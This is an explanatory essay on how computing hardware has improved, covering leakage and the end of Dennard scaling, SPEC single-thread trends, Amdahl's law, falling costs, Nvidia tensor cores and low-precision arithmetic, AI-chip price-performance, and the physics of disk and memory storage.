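A transistor turns on when the voltage on its control terminal passes a threshold. Below the threshold, an energy barrier blocks the current, but electrons vary in energy and a few always get over. The lower the barrier, the more of them leak through. The National Research Council's rule of thumb is that leakage rises tenfold for every 100 millivolts (mV) taken off the threshold:

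$$I_{\text{leak}} \propto 10^{-V_{\text{threshold}}/100\text{ mV}}$$

Transistor threshold voltages were once around 800 mV, and leakage current was too small to matter. At 300 mV, leakage is 100,000 times as large as at 800 mV. Another generation of Dennard scaling would lower the threshold from 300 to 214 mV and raise leakage about sevenfold. A National Research Council presentation (2011) puts the lowest threshold for a good switch at 200 to 300 mV.

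This also stopped the supply voltage from falling. A transistor's speed depends on the gap between supply and threshold voltages, so lowering the supply alone makes the transistor slower. According to the same presentation, the supply must be at least three times the threshold, which implies a minimum of 0.6 to 0.9 volts. Leakage began to constrain designs at the 130-nanometre generation. By the 90-nanometre generation it was affecting the power use of whole chips, and both voltages almost stopped falling.

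Dennard and colleagues had found the underlying problem in 1974, when they reported that leakage behaviour was the one characteristic that did not scale, because it depends on temperature rather than size. Cooling the chip would help, but the National Research Council judged that refrigeration usually costs more than it gains, except perhaps in very large computing centres.

### The same generation with voltage fixed

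The table repeats the calculation for an illustrative chip that starts with 100 million transistors, a 2 GHz clock and 60 watts of switching power.

| | Old chip | Voltage falls by 1.4 | Voltage fixed, faster clock | Voltage fixed, same power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors (millions) | 100 | 196 | 196 | 196 |
| Supply voltage | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Clock (GHz) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
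| Power (watts) | 60 | 60 | 118 | 60 |
| Total switching (old chip = 1) | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 1.4 |

If the voltage can't fall, raising the clock speed as before nearly doubles the chip's heat each generation. Two such generations would take a 60-watt chip past 200 watts, while the National Research Council puts the limit for air cooling at about 130. To stay at 60 watts, the designer has to slow the clock or leave half the transistors idle, and either way total switching rises by a factor of only 1.4. The gain per generation has dropped from κ³ to κ, which cuts the logarithmic growth rate to a third. With a new generation every two years, the doubling time would go from 1.4 years to 4.1.

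That changes the rate of improvement without lowering the level already reached. The real change was somewhat milder, because designers have still managed to lower the voltage slightly.

Chips had already become hot before Dennard scaling ended, because designers were raising clock speeds faster than the rule allowed. *Technologies and Computing Paradigms* (2022) compares Intel's 386 of 1986 with its Pentium 4 of 2003. The channel length, a key transistor dimension, shrank 11-fold, which under Dennard scaling should have made the clock about 11 times as fast, but it became 200 times as fast. Much of the extra speed came from splitting each instruction into more and shorter steps. A clock cycle lasted 60 to 90 basic gate delays in the late 1980s, but only 12 to 25 by 2003–04. Reducing that number further gained little speed and used more power.

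The National Research Council reports that, with the effect of better transistors removed, a Pentium 4 was about 6 times as fast as the older i486 but used 23 times the power. Intel abruptly cancelled a 4 GHz processor in 2004 because its power density would have required awkward cooling, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014).

So clock speed lost two sources of growth at about the same time. Even if voltage had kept falling, smaller transistors alone would have raised clock speeds by about 18% a year (again assuming two-year generations), less than half the earlier pace.

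### How fast single-thread speed has grown

Single-thread speed is how quickly a processor gets through a single sequence of instructions, called a thread. John Hennessy and David Patterson track it with SPEC's integer tests in "Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis" (2019), the opening chapter of their standard textbook. The doubling times below are calculated from their growth rates.

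| Period | Growth in speed per year | Doubling time | Growth in clock rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 22% | 3.5 years | under 15% |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 years | almost 40% |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 years | under 2% |
| 2011–2015 | under 12% | over 6 years | under 2% |
| From 2015 | 3.5% | 20 years | under 2% |

If speed had kept growing at 52% a year after 2003, processors in 2015 would have been at least 18 times faster than they were. They were about seven years behind the old trend. The 2003 slowdown only returned growth to its rate before 1986, and Hennessy and Patterson attribute the unusually fast growth in between to better processor designs. Growth did not fall below all the earlier rates in their record until after 2011.

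The stall is less severe in newer data. The Shape of Code's *relative performance of computers since the 1990s* (2026) fits a separate trend to the results from each version of the SPEC integer tests. Performance grew about 26% a year on the 1992 and 1995 versions, 14% on the next two and 10.5% on the 2017 version. The average desktop system improved tenfold in the decade after 1992, then took about two more decades to improve tenfold again.

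The two sources therefore disagree about both the boom and the stall. Hennessy and Patterson plot the best scores, while the Shape of Code plots average systems. The textbook's 3.5% also covers only a few years, because it predates nearly all the results from the 2017 tests. 10.5% is probably the better estimate of how fast SPEC scores have risen since 2017. It may still overstate single-thread progress, since the Shape of Code attributes some of the improvement since 2007 to programs that use several cores.

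This problem affects the older figures too. Hennessy and Patterson warn that since 2007 the fastest results have come from compilers that automatically split a program across cores. *A Detailed Historical and Statistical Analysis of the Influence of Hardware Artifacts* (Wang, Furman and colleagues, 2024) found that libquantum, a quantum-computing simulation in the 2006 tests, had an outsized effect on the overall score. That score is the geometric mean of 12 programs, so a hundredfold gain on one of them raises it by 47% even if the other 11 don't improve. SPEC dropped libquantum from the next version.

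Estimates made during the stall varied even more. *A Look Back at Single-Threaded CPU Performance* (2012) reports that Bill Dally of Nvidia had predicted 19% annual growth and then put the actual figure closer to 5%, while an AMD chart suggested that single-thread performance had started to fall. Hennessy and Patterson's figure for most of those years is 23%.

SPEC's newest tests, released in 2026, don't yet show how fast single-thread speed has improved recently. The review site ServeTheHome notes that there is no official way to convert between 2017 and 2026 scores. In its trial, three systems running a single copy of the integer tests got 55% to 58% of their scores on the 2017 tests, so a rough conversion may be possible. But the 2026 speed tests use more multithreading, so they measure single-thread speed less well.

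### Why more cores don't replace faster ones

Smaller transistors were still useful after clock speeds stalled, because designers could use them to build more cores (complete processing units on one chip) and larger caches (fast on-chip memory). Wang and colleagues give averages for the systems in each version of the SPEC tests:

| SPEC version | Cores | Clock (GHz) | Cache (megabytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
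| 1995 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 5 |
| 2000 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 12 |
| 2006 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 19 |
| 2017 | 16.5 | 2.6 | 31 |

Several slow cores use less energy than one fast core for the same amount of work. In data on Intel chips from the i486 to the Pentium 4, leaving out the effect of better transistors, power consumption rose in proportion to performance raised to the exponent 1.73. By that relationship, a core with half the performance uses 30% of the power, so two of them match the original core's total output with 60% of its power.

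The saving is available only if the work can be divided. Amdahl's law gives the speed-up from $N$ cores when a fraction $s$ of the work has to run in sequence:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{s + (1 - s)/N}$$

If 5% of a program's running time is sequential, the speed-up with 16 cores is 1/(0.05 + 0.95/16) = 9.1. With 32 cores it is 12.5, and it cannot exceed 20 however many cores are added. Doubling the number of cores from 16 to 32 therefore makes the program 37% faster, whereas making each of the 16 cores twice as fast would double its speed.

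Real machines show a similar pattern. On SPEC's 2026 integer speed test, an ASUS server with one 192-core AMD processor scored 7.47, and one with two of the same processors scored 8.46. Twice as many cores raised the score by 13%. An 18-core MacBook Pro scored 3.90 on the same test, more than half as much as the server with 192 cores. (The laptop's cores are of a different design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of core count.)

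Adding cores doesn't remove the limit on heat. The National Research Council estimated that simpler cores could cut the energy per instruction by at most about tenfold compared with chips like the Pentium 4. It expected power to limit the growth of parallel systems too within a decade, by about 2020.

### Whether computing kept getting cheaper

Coyle and Hampton matched SPEC results to processor prices. They distinguish the speed of a single task from throughput, which makes better use of many cores. The table gives the annual logarithmic rates at which the cost of integer computing fell in their data.

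| Period | Cost of speed on one task | Cost of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 2005–2015 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 2015–2022 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Total improvement, 2000–2022 | about 22-fold | about 530-fold |

A firm that handles thousands of independent web requests could use nearly all of the 530-fold improvement, but someone running one long calculation that can't be divided got only a 22-fold improvement. Whether the trend broke therefore depends on what the buyer uses the computer for.

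Coyle and Hampton give different dates for the start of the slowdown. The abstract of their working paper dates it to the mid-2010s "but not earlier". The abstract of the journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (2023), dates it to 2010, again "but not earlier". Hampton's *The cost of computing and the productivity puzzle* (2023) mentions both a slight slowdown around 2010 and one since 2015.

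Their regression can't show which of these dates is right, because they fixed the possible breaks at 2005 and 2015 in advance. They chose 2005 because Dennard scaling ended around then, and 2015 to make the periods roughly even. Their results also contradict "not earlier", since the fall in cost slowed significantly after 2005 on three of the four measures. The fall in the cost of integer throughput, for example, slowed from 0.59 a year to 0.25. Their claim fits performance better than cost. Throughput per processor kept rising at about its old pace until around 2015, but buyers were presumably paying more for chips with more cores.

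Other evidence points to an earlier slowdown in price-performance. Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, cite official US data in which chip performance per dollar grew by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 and by less than 10% a year from 2008. AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in Geekbench score per CPU price*, which uses a different benchmark, found growth of about 16% a year between 2006 and 2020. That is close to the roughly 15% a year implied by Coyle and Hampton's figures for single integer tasks from 2005 to 2015.

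These sources suggest that ordinary processors kept getting cheaper for a given amount of computing, but the decline slowed by roughly half or more in the mid-2000s and slowed again about a decade later. Coyle and Hampton's more optimistic conclusion also relies on graphics chips, whose cost per operation fell at a rate of 0.19 a year after 2015.

### Cost per transistor

Moore's original argument was about the cost per component, so a chip generation that fits in more transistors without making them cheaper would not follow Moore's law in its original form. Doubling the density halves the cost per transistor only if finished silicon costs the same per unit area as before. If it costs 40% more, each transistor becomes 30% cheaper. If it costs more than twice as much, each transistor becomes more expensive.

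Newer generations of chips need much more expensive factories. Thompson and Spanuth put the cost of one factory at $7 billion in 2018, plus a roughly equal amount to design a new generation of chips and get it into production. Of the 25 companies that made leading-edge chips around 2000, only three were still investing enough to stay at the leading edge. Factory and development costs are mostly fixed, so the cost per transistor also depends on how many chips a company sells. A new generation can be cheaper per transistor for a phone processor that sells in the hundreds of millions but more expensive for a chip with a small market.

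Experts disagree about how much the decline in cost per transistor has slowed. Slides from a talk by Hennessy (2020) list improvements in cost per transistor as slowing down. But Coyle and Hampton cite work by the economist David Byrne and colleagues, who built a price index by counting the transistors on the chips that manufacturers sold. From the late 2000s, the fall in prices slowed less on that index than in official statistics. However, the index covers many types of chip, including ones made with older methods, so it could keep falling even if the newest processors had stopped getting cheaper per transistor.

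Neither source settles whether the cost per transistor is still falling in the most recent generations. Working this out requires the price of a finished wafer and the share of working chips on it for each generation, and manufacturers treat both as trade secrets. If the cost per transistor has stopped falling, further gains in price-performance have to come from using each transistor better, as chips specialised for one kind of work do.

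## Specialised chips and lower numerical precision

An ordinary processor uses almost none of its energy for arithmetic. In *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, describes an ARM processor that uses about 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per instruction, while a 16-bit addition takes only 0.032. Nearly all the rest goes on fetching the instruction, decoding it and controlling what runs next. A chip built for one kind of work can skip most of this, so it can do much more with transistors that are hardly improving.

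### Why matrix arithmetic suits special circuits

Computers running neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices takes $n^3$ multiplications and nearly as many additions, but uses only $2n^2$ input numbers, so each one is used in $n$ multiplications. The order of the steps is known in advance and most of them don't depend on each other, so a chip can do thousands at once.

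Reusing numbers saves energy because moving data takes more energy than calculating with it. By Dally's figures, reading a 32-bit number from main memory takes 640 picojoules, reading it from a small memory beside the arithmetic circuits takes 5, and multiplying it takes 3.7.

Large instructions also save energy, because a GPU uses about 30 picojoules to fetch and decode an instruction and collect its inputs, however much arithmetic the instruction contains.

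| Instruction (16-bit numbers) | Operations | Energy for arithmetic (picojoules) | Total energy per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One multiplication and addition | 2 | 1.5 | 15.8 |
| Four multiplications and additions | 8 | 6 | 4.5 |
| Multiplication of two 4 × 4 matrices | 128 | 110 | 1.1 |

Nvidia added the matrix instruction in 2017 with its Volta generation of chips and named the circuits that carry it out tensor cores. The first version multiplied two 4 × 4 matrices and added a third, completing 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock cycle (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026, *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*). Later versions handle larger matrices.

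Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) devotes much more of the chip to the same operation. Each multiplier in its large grid passes numbers to its neighbours, so a number read from memory once can be used in many multiplications.

Engineers can't keep improving efficiency indefinitely by cutting instruction overhead. In a later talk in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally (2026) put this overhead at about 11% in current GPUs, so removing it completely would make them only about a tenth more efficient.

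### What fewer bits save

In long multiplication, every digit of one number meets every digit of the other. A multiplier circuit works the same way, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of bits. An adder's size grows only in proportion. Dally's figures, for an older 45-nanometre process, show both patterns:

| Operation | Energy (picojoules) | Area (square micrometres) |
|---|---|---|
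| 8-bit whole-number addition | 0.03 | 36 |
| 32-bit whole-number addition | 0.1 | 137 |
| 8-bit whole-number multiplication | 0.2 | 282 |
| 32-bit whole-number multiplication | 3.1 | 3,495 |
| 16-bit floating-point multiplication | 1.1 | 1,640 |
| 32-bit floating-point multiplication | 3.7 | 7,700 |

Going from 32 to 8 bits makes a whole-number multiplier 12 times smaller and an adder about four times smaller. It also cuts memory use and memory traffic to a quarter.

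The disadvantage is rounding. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, while the numbers in a neural network vary enormously in size. One remedy is to give each group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale factor, so the 16 values cover only the range that group needs. Another is to cut off a few extreme values so the rest can be stored more accurately. Dally says Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, uses both methods and is about as accurate as an ordinary 6-bit format.

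Low precision is harder to use in training than in running a finished model, because training adds up many tiny corrections that rounding can wipe out. Chips therefore usually multiply at low precision and add up the results at higher precision. The first tensor cores could multiply 16-bit numbers and keep the sums in 32 bits. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model largely in 8-bit arithmetic in 2024. A year later, Nvidia researchers trained a 12-billion-parameter model mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, with results close to those of 8-bit training. They kept some layers at higher precision, so the run as a whole was slower than the chip's peak 4-bit speed.

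Precision can be halved only five times between 32 bits and 1, and Nvidia has already halved it three times. If each of the last two halvings doubled FLOP/s, the total gain would be fourfold, which is less than three years' progress at the pace Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for 16-bit arithmetic. Even this is optimistic, since a network built from one-bit numbers might have to be larger to work equally well.

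### One chip, two measures

Del Sozzo and colleagues note that FLOP/s usually doubles when the number of bits halves. If a chip followed this rule exactly, its bit-operations per second (operations per second multiplied by the bits in each number) would stay the same when the number of bits halved.

| Bits per number | Trillion FLOP/s | Trillion bit-operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,000 | 16,000 |
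| 8 | 2,000 | 16,000 |
| 4 | 4,000 | 16,000 |

Suppose the previous model was just as fast at 16 bits but couldn't use shorter numbers. A chart of the highest FLOP/s available would show a fourfold jump when the new chip came out, while a chart of bit-operations would show no change.

The better measure depends on the work. Someone whose model runs equally well at 4 bits gets four times as much done, but someone who needs 16 bits gains nothing. US export controls use bit-operations, under the name "total processing performance", and count whichever precision gives a chip its highest score.

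Real chips don't always follow the doubling rule. Nvidia's B300 of 2025 does 4,500 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 14,000 trillion at 4 bits, which is 3.1 times as many. Its bit-operations rise from 36,000 trillion to 56,000 trillion a second, so a chip that is especially fast at low precision scores higher even on this measure.

### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

The rapid improvement of AI chips is known as "Huang's law", after Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang. *Heeding Huang's Law*, an Nvidia blog post by Merritt, credits the name to IEEE Spectrum. The law has no fixed definition. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* quotes a 2020 Wall Street Journal column that defines it as performance more than doubling every two years. Nvidia has since claimed much faster growth.

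In 2023 Dally attributed a thousandfold gain over about ten years to four factors. In 2026 he extended the comparison to the Blackwell chips of 2024 and described a 5,000-fold gain over 12 years.

| Source of gain | 1,000-fold gain (2023 talk) | 5,000-fold gain (2026 talk) |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 | 32 |
| Larger instructions | 12.5 | about 13 |
| Better manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 |
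| Skipping zeros | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies counted as one GPU | – | 2 |

The 13 comes from dividing 5,000 by the other factors. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a Blackwell GPU joins two of the largest that manufacturers can make. Skipping zeros, or sparsity, works only if at least two of every four numbers are zero.

Nearly all of the latest fivefold improvement came from halving the number of bits again and adding the second die. Manufacturing and larger instructions together contributed a factor of only about 1.25. Nvidia could add more dies, but each one needs more silicon and power, so this raises a GPU's speed much more than its performance per dollar. Better manufacturing is the most repeatable source of improvement in the table, but it contributed only a factor of three in 12 years.

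Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise Huang's law on similar grounds. The version Nvidia presented in 2024 compares the P100 of 2016, which performs 19 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, with the B200, which performs 20,000 trillion at 4 bits with sparsity. That is growth of 138% a year, based on five GPUs. They object that mixing precisions overstates past progress, and that the trend is a poor guide to the future because the number of bits can't keep falling.

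The table removes the one-time gains one after another to show how much they matter. The last row also excludes the 5.9-fold gain from the P100 to the V100, the first chip with tensor cores.

| What the comparison includes | Gain, 2016–2024 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, as Nvidia presented it | 1,050-fold | 0.8 years |
| Without shorter numbers | 263-fold | 1.0 years |
| Also without sparsity | 132-fold | 1.1 years |
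| Also per die | 66-fold | 1.3 years |
| Also without the first tensor cores | 11-fold | 2.3 years |

The remaining improvement is slightly slower than Moore's law. This calculation is rough and may underestimate Nvidia, whose engineers have so far kept finding new one-time gains. But they would have to find new kinds of gains to stay on Huang's curve.

### Trends across Nvidia's datacentre chips

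Del Sozzo and colleagues collected specifications for 102 Nvidia datacentre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025 and fitted an exponential trend to each measure.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP/s at 16 bits | 62% | 1.43 years |
| FLOP/s at 32 bits | 51% | 1.67 years |
| Memory size | 23% | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.03 years |
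| Power | 5% | 15 years |

Launch prices are in current dollars and are missing for about a third of the chips. The price of each year's fastest GPU rose even faster, doubling every 3.4 years.

The researchers present their work as comparing like with like. It comes much closer to that than Huang's law does, but both of its trends still include one-time gains from switching to less precise arithmetic. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the 16-bit series uses 32-bit speeds until then. From 2020, the 32-bit series counts tensor cores working in a format called TF32, which takes up 32 bits in memory but rounds numbers to about the same accuracy as 16-bit ones before multiplying them.

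Earlier studies by Epoch AI found slower growth, 36% a year at 16 bits and 28% at 32. They covered 170 devices from several makers and fitted separate trends for ordinary circuits and tensor cores, which leaves out the gain from moving to tensor cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues combine the two because they compete for the same space on the chip. Combining them makes sense for a buyer who wants to know how much faster machine learning has become, but Epoch AI's approach may be safer for forecasting, since Nvidia can introduce tensor cores only once.

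Many scientific simulations need 64-bit arithmetic, but the speed of Nvidia's GPUs at it peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since, as the company gave chip space to AI circuits. By 2025 AMD's best GPU was 63 times as fast as Nvidia's at 64-bit arithmetic but only 12% faster at 16-bit.

### Arithmetic has outgrown memory

Since 16-bit speed has grown by 62% a year and memory bandwidth by 23%, the amount of arithmetic a GPU can do for each byte it reads has risen by about 32% a year, or roughly 160-fold over 18 years. A program has to reuse its data that much more to use the chip's full speed.

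An H100 with 94 gigabytes of memory can do about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second but can read only 3.4 trillion bytes from memory in that time, so it must do about 290 operations per byte to reach full speed. When a language model generates text for one user, the chip reads each of the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) once for every word or part of a word. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and needs one multiplication and one addition, so the chip does only one operation per byte and its arithmetic circuits run at about 0.3% of their peak speed.

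A chip serving many users at once can read each weight once and apply it to all of their texts. Using 4-bit instead of 16-bit weights also cuts the bytes it reads to a quarter, so text for a single user can appear up to four times as fast even if the arithmetic is no faster. A chart of bit-operations would not show this speedup.

Another option is to build the weights into the chip, as the start-up Taalas does. The chip then doesn't have to fetch them from memory, and a circuit that always multiplies by the same number can be simpler than a general multiplier. But a new model needs a new chip, and the model may no longer be competitive by the time the chip has been designed and made. Dally prefers programmable GPUs because they can adapt to new algorithms.

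Such a chip could still produce a one-time jump in the speed of running one fixed model, though it would not speed up training. Speed for a single user depends mostly on memory bandwidth, which usually improves by 23% a year, so a tenfold speedup would equal about 11 years of progress.

### Whether tensor cores and the TPU were level jumps

GPU performance per dollar seemed to be improving slowly when tensor cores arrived. AI Impacts (2017) had used specifications and launch prices from Wikipedia to estimate that 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar was growing tenfold every 10 to 16 years. A second dataset, of measured benchmark scores, gave a doubling time of 3.7 years, or tenfold growth every 12 years. Grace (2017), in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow*, called the slowdown tentative because the records conflicted and probably still contained errors.

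On Dally's chart, the peak speed of Nvidia's best chip rose from 21 trillion operations a second in 2016 to 125 trillion in 2017, when the V100 added tensor cores. From 2012 to 2016, peak speed had risen about 5.4-fold, a logarithmic rate of roughly 0.42 a year. At that rate, the V100's 5.9-fold gain would have taken about four years, so the chip arrived about three years ahead of the earlier trend.

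The V100 looks more like a jump when measured against the slower trend in price-performance. If it cost the same as the P100, it came 7 to 11 years ahead of that trend, and the upper estimate passes the ten-year threshold for a moderate jump. But if it cost a quarter more than the P100, even the upper estimate would fall below ten years.

Training also involves work that tensor cores can't do. If matrix multiplication took 80% of training time on the older chip (an illustrative figure), Amdahl's law gives a threefold overall speed-up, and the V100 came only about 4 to 7 years early. It was a large step, but probably not a level jump by AI Impacts' test.

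Dally reports that better software alone made training on Nvidia's A100 up to 2.5 times as fast over two and a half years. Because a new chip's full benefit can arrive well after its launch, training speed improves more smoothly than chip specifications suggest.

Google's first TPU is a stronger candidate for a jump. According to a reader's comment on AI Impacts' estimate, Google said the chip was 15 to 30 times as fast as the processors and GPUs of its day. At equal cost, that would be 12 to 24 years of progress on the slow trend. But this was Google's own comparison, and the chip only ran trained models, using 8-bit numbers. Google also kept it for internal use. AI Impacts estimated that TPUs provided about 1.05 billion FLOP/s per dollar, worse than the cheapest ordinary processors it had looked at. Google's own computing costs may therefore have dropped sharply without a similar drop in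 the prices other buyers paid.

### What a dollar has bought since 2023

Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the peak bit-operations of all AI chips sold in a quarter by the money spent on them. In 2025 dollars, the average rose from about 560 billion bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 trillion at the end of 2025. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), compared with about 40% when calculated from the first and last quarters alone.

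Performance per dollar grew 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly 100% a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation spread. It grows in spurts because a chip's price changes little once it is on sale. The H100's performance per dollar improved by only a quarter in three years, so most of the progress came when buyers switched to newer chips. By the last quarter of 2025, the two Blackwell products, the GB200 and GB300, made up nearly four fifths of spending.

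| Chip | Performance per dollar (H100 = 1) | Share of spending, late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1.00 | 1% |
| Nvidia GB200 | 1.76 | 26% |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.33 | 53% |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 4.38 | 2% |
| Google TPU v6e | 5.88 | 3% |
| Other | 2.42 | 15% |

Much of Blackwell's improvement came from its pricing. By Dally's figures, Blackwell does about 2.5 times as many bit-operations as the previous generation, mostly because it has a second die. Epoch AI's score of 1.76 for the GB200 then implies that buyers paid only about 1.4 times as much. The gain might have been much smaller if Nvidia had charged twice as much for twice the silicon.

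The GB300's score also appears to depend on 4-bit arithmetic. If the ratio of its 4-bit speed to its 8-bit speed is the same as the B300's, it would score about 1.5 for a buyer who can use only 8-bit numbers, which is worse than the GB200. The average for late 2025 would then be nearly a fifth lower.

The scores for Google and Amazon are inflated because Epoch AI prices their chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin. If Google sold the TPU v6e for 2.5 times what it pays, the chip would be no better value than a GB300. The difference in pricing barely affects the average, since Google and Amazon's chips account for a small share of spending, but it matters a great deal to anyone looking for the best value.

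Peak figures overstate what every chip achieves in practice. Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that Nvidia calculates them at a clock speed the chip can hold only briefly before it gets too hot. Memory and networks slow real work further. Meta, for example, reported using 38% to 43% of peak when it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model. The trend would still be right if that share stayed constant, but the share may be falling because arithmetic performance is improving faster than memory. Epoch AI's prices also leave out the rest of the server.

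| Estimate of computing per dollar | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 32-bit | 2011–2017 | 15–26% | 3.0–4.8 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 32-bit | 2007–2025 | 31% | 2.5 years |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, bit-operations | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

The estimates in this table cover different kinds of chips, so they do not establish that progress has accelerated. AI Impacts included consumer graphics cards and had almost no chips with tensor cores. Epoch AI's own figures show no acceleration over a longer period. It finds the GB300 about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which also works out at 49% a year.

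### Purchases and rents in 2026

Epoch AI's series stops before Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin. Kerravala (2026), in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*, reports that the largest cloud companies brought it into production in about a month, half the time they needed for Blackwell. If spending shifts to Vera Rubin as quickly, and its price rises by less than its performance, the next spurt in average price-performance could be more abrupt than the last.

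Renting computing power became more expensive in late 2026. Сизов (2026), in *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, gives two indexes of the hourly rent for a Blackwell B200. In the three months to early December, the index from the data company Ornn rose from $6.38 to $8.92, and the one from SemiAnalysis rose from $5.52 to $6.62. A dollar of rent therefore bought 17% to 28% less computing on the same chip than it had three months earlier. A price-performance frontier that records only the best values to date would not show this decline.

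Higher rents didn't necessarily make AI more expensive to use. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that GPU rents rose during the year while token prices fell. Tokens are the pieces of text by which companies charge for using their models. Better software and cheaper models could explain why their price fell despite higher rents.

The rise in rents may not last. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who say that some AI start-ups have committed to more servers than they can use. If enough of that spare capacity reaches the market, rents could fall and a dollar could buy more computing without any improvement in the chips.

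## The cost of memory and storage

Computers keep data mainly on hard disks, in flash chips and in working memory, or DRAM (dynamic random-access memory). Hard disks store data magnetically and flash chips store it as trapped electric charge, and both keep it when the power is off. DRAM holds whatever the processor is using and loses it without power. For decades all three became cheaper mainly because manufacturers kept shrinking the spot that holds one bit. Each ran into a different physical limit. Since late 2025 the price of DRAM has risen about sixfold.

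### Seventy years of prices

The longest records are McCallum's lists of advertised prices, which begin in 1956 for disks and 1957 for memory. Stanford's *Memory Prices* continues both lists using the cheapest retail price at each date, so it doesn't show what a typical buyer paid. The prices below are rounded from McCallum's lists and not adjusted for inflation. The 2024 row comes from the website Cost of Computing.

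| Year | Disk, dollars per gigabyte | Yearly fall since previous price | Working memory, dollars per gigabyte | Yearly fall since previous price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 9.2 million | | | |
| 1960 | | | 5.2 billion | |
| 1970 | | | 730 million | 18% |
| 1980 | 200,000 | 15% | 6.5 million | 38% |
| 1990 | 9,000 | 27% | 100,000 | 34% |
| 2000 | 10 | 49% | 1,000 | 37% |
| 2010 | 0.08 | 38% | 20 | 32% |
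| 2024 | 0.015 | 11% | 3 | 13% |

Working memory in the 1960s consisted mostly of magnetic cores, tiny rings threaded onto wires. When chips replaced them in the 1970s, the yearly fall in price roughly doubled. The new technology seems to have caused this change, though the figure for the 1960s is based on only three prices.

AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* fitted exponentials to McCallum's memory data after adjusting for inflation. The price fell by an average of 36% a year from 1957 to 2018, but by only 15% a year from 2010. A second dataset, from the market research firm Objective Analysis, gave declines of 33% and 12%. AI Impacts warns that the two datasets may share data. It also describes the whole series as DRAM, although manufacturers didn't sell DRAM until the 1970s.

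### Magnetic grains on disks

A disk drive contains spinning platters coated with a thin film of magnetic grains. A head flying just above the surface magnetises small patches of the film in one direction or the other, and each patch stores a bit. Engineers measure progress by areal density, the number of bits per square inch. A platter and its head cost about the same whatever the density, so doubling the density roughly halves the cost per gigabyte. IBM's first disk drive, in 1956, stored about 2,000 bits per square inch, and current drives store well over a trillion.

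At a trillion bits per square inch, each bit occupies about 645 square nanometres. The grains are roughly 8 nanometres across, so a bit covers about ten of them. Because grains have irregular shapes, the edges of a bit are ragged. With fewer grains per bit, the signal is harder to distinguish from the noise, so smaller bits need smaller grains.

But heat can flip a small grain at random. The average time before this happens is

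$$\tau = \tau_0\, e^{KV/k_B T}$$

where $\tau_0$ is about a nanosecond, $K$ is the energy per unit volume that holds the magnetisation in place, $V$ is the grain's volume and $k_B T$ is the typical thermal energy. If $KV$ is 60 times $k_B T$, a grain lasts 3.6 billion years on average. With half the volume, it lasts three hours.

A material with a larger $K$ restores the stability but needs a stronger magnetic field to write on, and the magnetic properties of the head's tip limit the field the head can produce. Engineers can fairly easily get any two of small grains, stable storage and writability, but getting all three requires changing how the drive records.

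Perpendicular recording, which reached the market in 2005, was one such change. Earlier drives magnetised the grains along the surface, while perpendicular drives magnetise them up or down. The grains can then be narrow columns that take up less of the surface without losing as much volume. A soft magnetic layer under the film also strengthens the field from the head, so manufacturers can use materials with a larger $K$.

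In heat-assisted recording, a laser in the head heats a tiny spot on the disk for about a nanosecond, which makes the material easy to magnetise. The spot is stable again once it cools. Drives can therefore use iron-platinum grains that no head could write on at room temperature. Researchers worked on the method for more than two decades, and Seagate launched 30-terabyte drives based on it in 2024.

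### What better heads did to the trend

The fastest progress came from better ways of reading data. Early heads detected a bit with a coil, in which the passing magnetic field induced a voltage. As bits shrank, their fields weakened, and so did the signal. In 1991 IBM introduced magnetoresistive heads, whose electrical resistance changes in a magnetic field, giving a much stronger signal from the same bit. A more sensitive version, based on the giant magnetoresistance effect, followed in 1997.

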